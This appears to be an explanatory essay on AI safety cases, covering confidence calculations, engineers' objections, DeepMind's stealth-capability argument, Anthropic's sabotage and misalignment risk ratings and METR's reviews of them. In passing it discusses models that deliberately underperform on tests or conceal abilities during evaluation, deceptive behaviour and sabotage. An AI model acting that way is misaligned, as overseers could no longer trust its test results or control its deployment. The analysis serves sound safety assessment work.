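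The second claim gets less support for the same reason that simulated miles can't fully establish the shuttle's safety. A model capable of dangerous stealth might still fail the tests, either because the tasks don't resemble real use or because the model deliberately underperforms. If such a model has a 25% chance of failing, a failure multiplies the odds that the ability is missing by at most four, however long the tests run.

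The reviewers decided against giving numbers like these because the inputs would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued having to examine it from several angles, but they found the outputs "not directly useful". DeepMind had not given its confidence in the top claim, and the reviewers didn't calculate one because they thought the argument had unanswered objections.

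The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, though this is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, but the CrowdStrike case shows that one change with privileged access can cause severe harm before anyone has time to respond.

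The scope of the case was also unclear. DeepMind's argument covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes products such as Android and Search. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether DeepMind had used the case to make a deployment decision. They also warned that the argument may not stay true for long, because developers are working to increase situational awareness to make their products more useful.

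### Objections from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a more basic objection from the perspective of engineers in older industries. They say that most work on AI safety cases begins when the model is finished and argues that it is safe because tests have found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and bird-strike testing is only one of the checks. They would want an AI safety case to include earlier decisions, such as what to leave out of the training data so that the model knows less about making weapons.

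The DeepMind reviewers similarly argued that tests of a product can't justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about the organization and process that produced it. Such evidence would be useful for the same reason that a different kind of trial is useful for the shuttle. Even if a model's behavior during tests conceals an ability, assessors can still examine how its developers chose the training data.

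Feakins and colleagues also ask what counts as a hazard. Some AI safety cases consider only catastrophes, which one influential paper defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. It is odd to call a model's badly specified goal a hazard only when the expected damage passes that threshold. A developer that ignores smaller harms may also miss early signs of a fault that later causes greater harm.

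Their proposal for handling extreme risks is less convincing. They point out that if human extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a negligible chance of it makes the calculated risk infinite. They suggest the British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop adding precautions when their cost would grossly exceed their benefit. But no finite cost is too high for reducing the chance of an infinite harm, so the rule gives no stopping point. Somebody still has to put a finite value on the harm or set a maximum probability for it.

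Their worked example gives no confidence figures, and they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for systems this uncertain. The example's top claim is that a model does not lead to catastrophic impact, and the supporting argument examines two identified dangers, deceptive behavior and help with weapons of mass destruction. A real case in this form would need a sideclaim that this list of dangers is complete.

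Barrett and colleagues want decision-makers to show that they understand a safety case, because AI can now write a coherent one that nobody in the company understands. The decision-maker would sign a statement covering the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why this is the right decision to be considering. The statement would also list what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether the decision depends on each item. The decision-maker could rely on an expert's judgment but would have to explain why that trust is justified.

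A register like this would show where an executive is relying on trust, which a confidence of 17% can't do, but not how large the remaining risk is. Barrett and colleagues tried the method on their fictional robotics company and on the argument, from a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. They found it prompted changes to the company's safety case and to the system. But they played the roles themselves, so the trial doesn't show how real executives would respond.

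### What numbers can still do

The team also used the incident-response example, more usefully, to compare two ways of spending its time. It could investigate whether attacks may go undetected for weeks, or whether managers may ignore the shutdown protocol under pressure. It assumed that refuting the first doubt would raise confidence in the detection evidence from 0.6 to 0.85, which would raise confidence in the whole step from 17% to 25%. It assumed that refuting the second would raise confidence in the shutdown evidence from 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise confidence in the whole step from 17% to 20%.

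The 17% means little, but the comparison between the two doubts is more reliable. Because the inputs are multiplied, refuting the first doubt multiplies the result by 1.42 and refuting the second multiplies it by 1.13, whatever the other five inputs are. An assessor could be badly wrong about all five and still rank the two options correctly. This is a good reason to use such figures for comparisons, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

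The team's next step was weaker. To set priorities, it added the probability that each doubt holds to the gain from refuting it, then divided by the effort required:

- Undetected attacks: (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38
- Ignored protocol: (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85

The gains are so small compared with the probabilities that they barely affect the scores. Without the gains, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. The team noticed the difference in scale and advised developers to check how much the ranking depends on the weights they choose.

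A team can also use the numbers to find the weakest input, which here is the detection evidence at 0.6. This is easy to do without a formula when there are seven inputs, but a full case may have hundreds. The team can also use the calculation to decide when to work on a different input. Even perfect detection evidence would raise confidence in the step to only 29%, so after a while the team would do better to check whether its shutdown drills are realistic.

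Developers have no agreed threshold for deciding when a whole safety case is good enough. Standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much rigor each level of risk requires, but in 2025 the team knew of no equivalent for the most advanced AI models. The team suggested including a probability in the top claim, for example that the chance of misuse causing more than a given amount of damage is below a given percentage. A decision-maker could weigh that risk against the benefits of release, but the developer would still need evidence for the percentage and confidence in the argument behind it.

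### How developers describe their confidence

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed arguments of this kind. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets out the company's case about sabotage as a series of numbered claims, such as what experience with earlier models would lead one to expect. In a separate report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that the model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It calls that risk "very low but not negligible", which could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a million.

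METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the rating, but considered several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without major incidents.

A few weeks without incident are very weak statistical evidence about catastrophes. At 95% confidence, four weeks without a catastrophe support only the claim that catastrophes happen less than three times every four weeks on average. Those weeks are better evidence about lesser incidents, which should be more common and might give warning of something worse.

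METR was more critical of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development was "very low". METR (2026) wrote in an updated review, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The review allowed for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR objected to the argument, and the risk might still be very low.

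Anthropic's risk ratings have changed during the year. A risk assessment it had published by April still rated the overall risk "Very low", but higher than before. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of a document about a newer model, which has two configurations called Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The summary had given the alignment risk as "low", while the main text gave it as "very low". Later, when it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

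Greater uncertainty is a sound reason to raise a risk rating. Under the chain of confidence formula, if a catastrophe is a thousand times as likely when the developer's argument is wrong, a fall in confidence from 99% to 90% raises the total risk about ninefold. A one-word label doesn't show whether the estimated risk or the confidence in the argument has changed. Anthropic explained the reason in this case, but its ratings would be easier to compare across models if it stated the risk and its confidence in the argument separately.

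Developers may also lose confidence because their tests saturate, meaning that more capable models no longer get higher scores. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic did not believe in August 2026 that AI had doubled the speed of its own research, but it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were starting to saturate. Saturation is a serious problem for any argument from inability, because a model that scores near the top has shown that it can do the tasks. The developer then needs harder tests that the model fails, or a different argument for releasing it.
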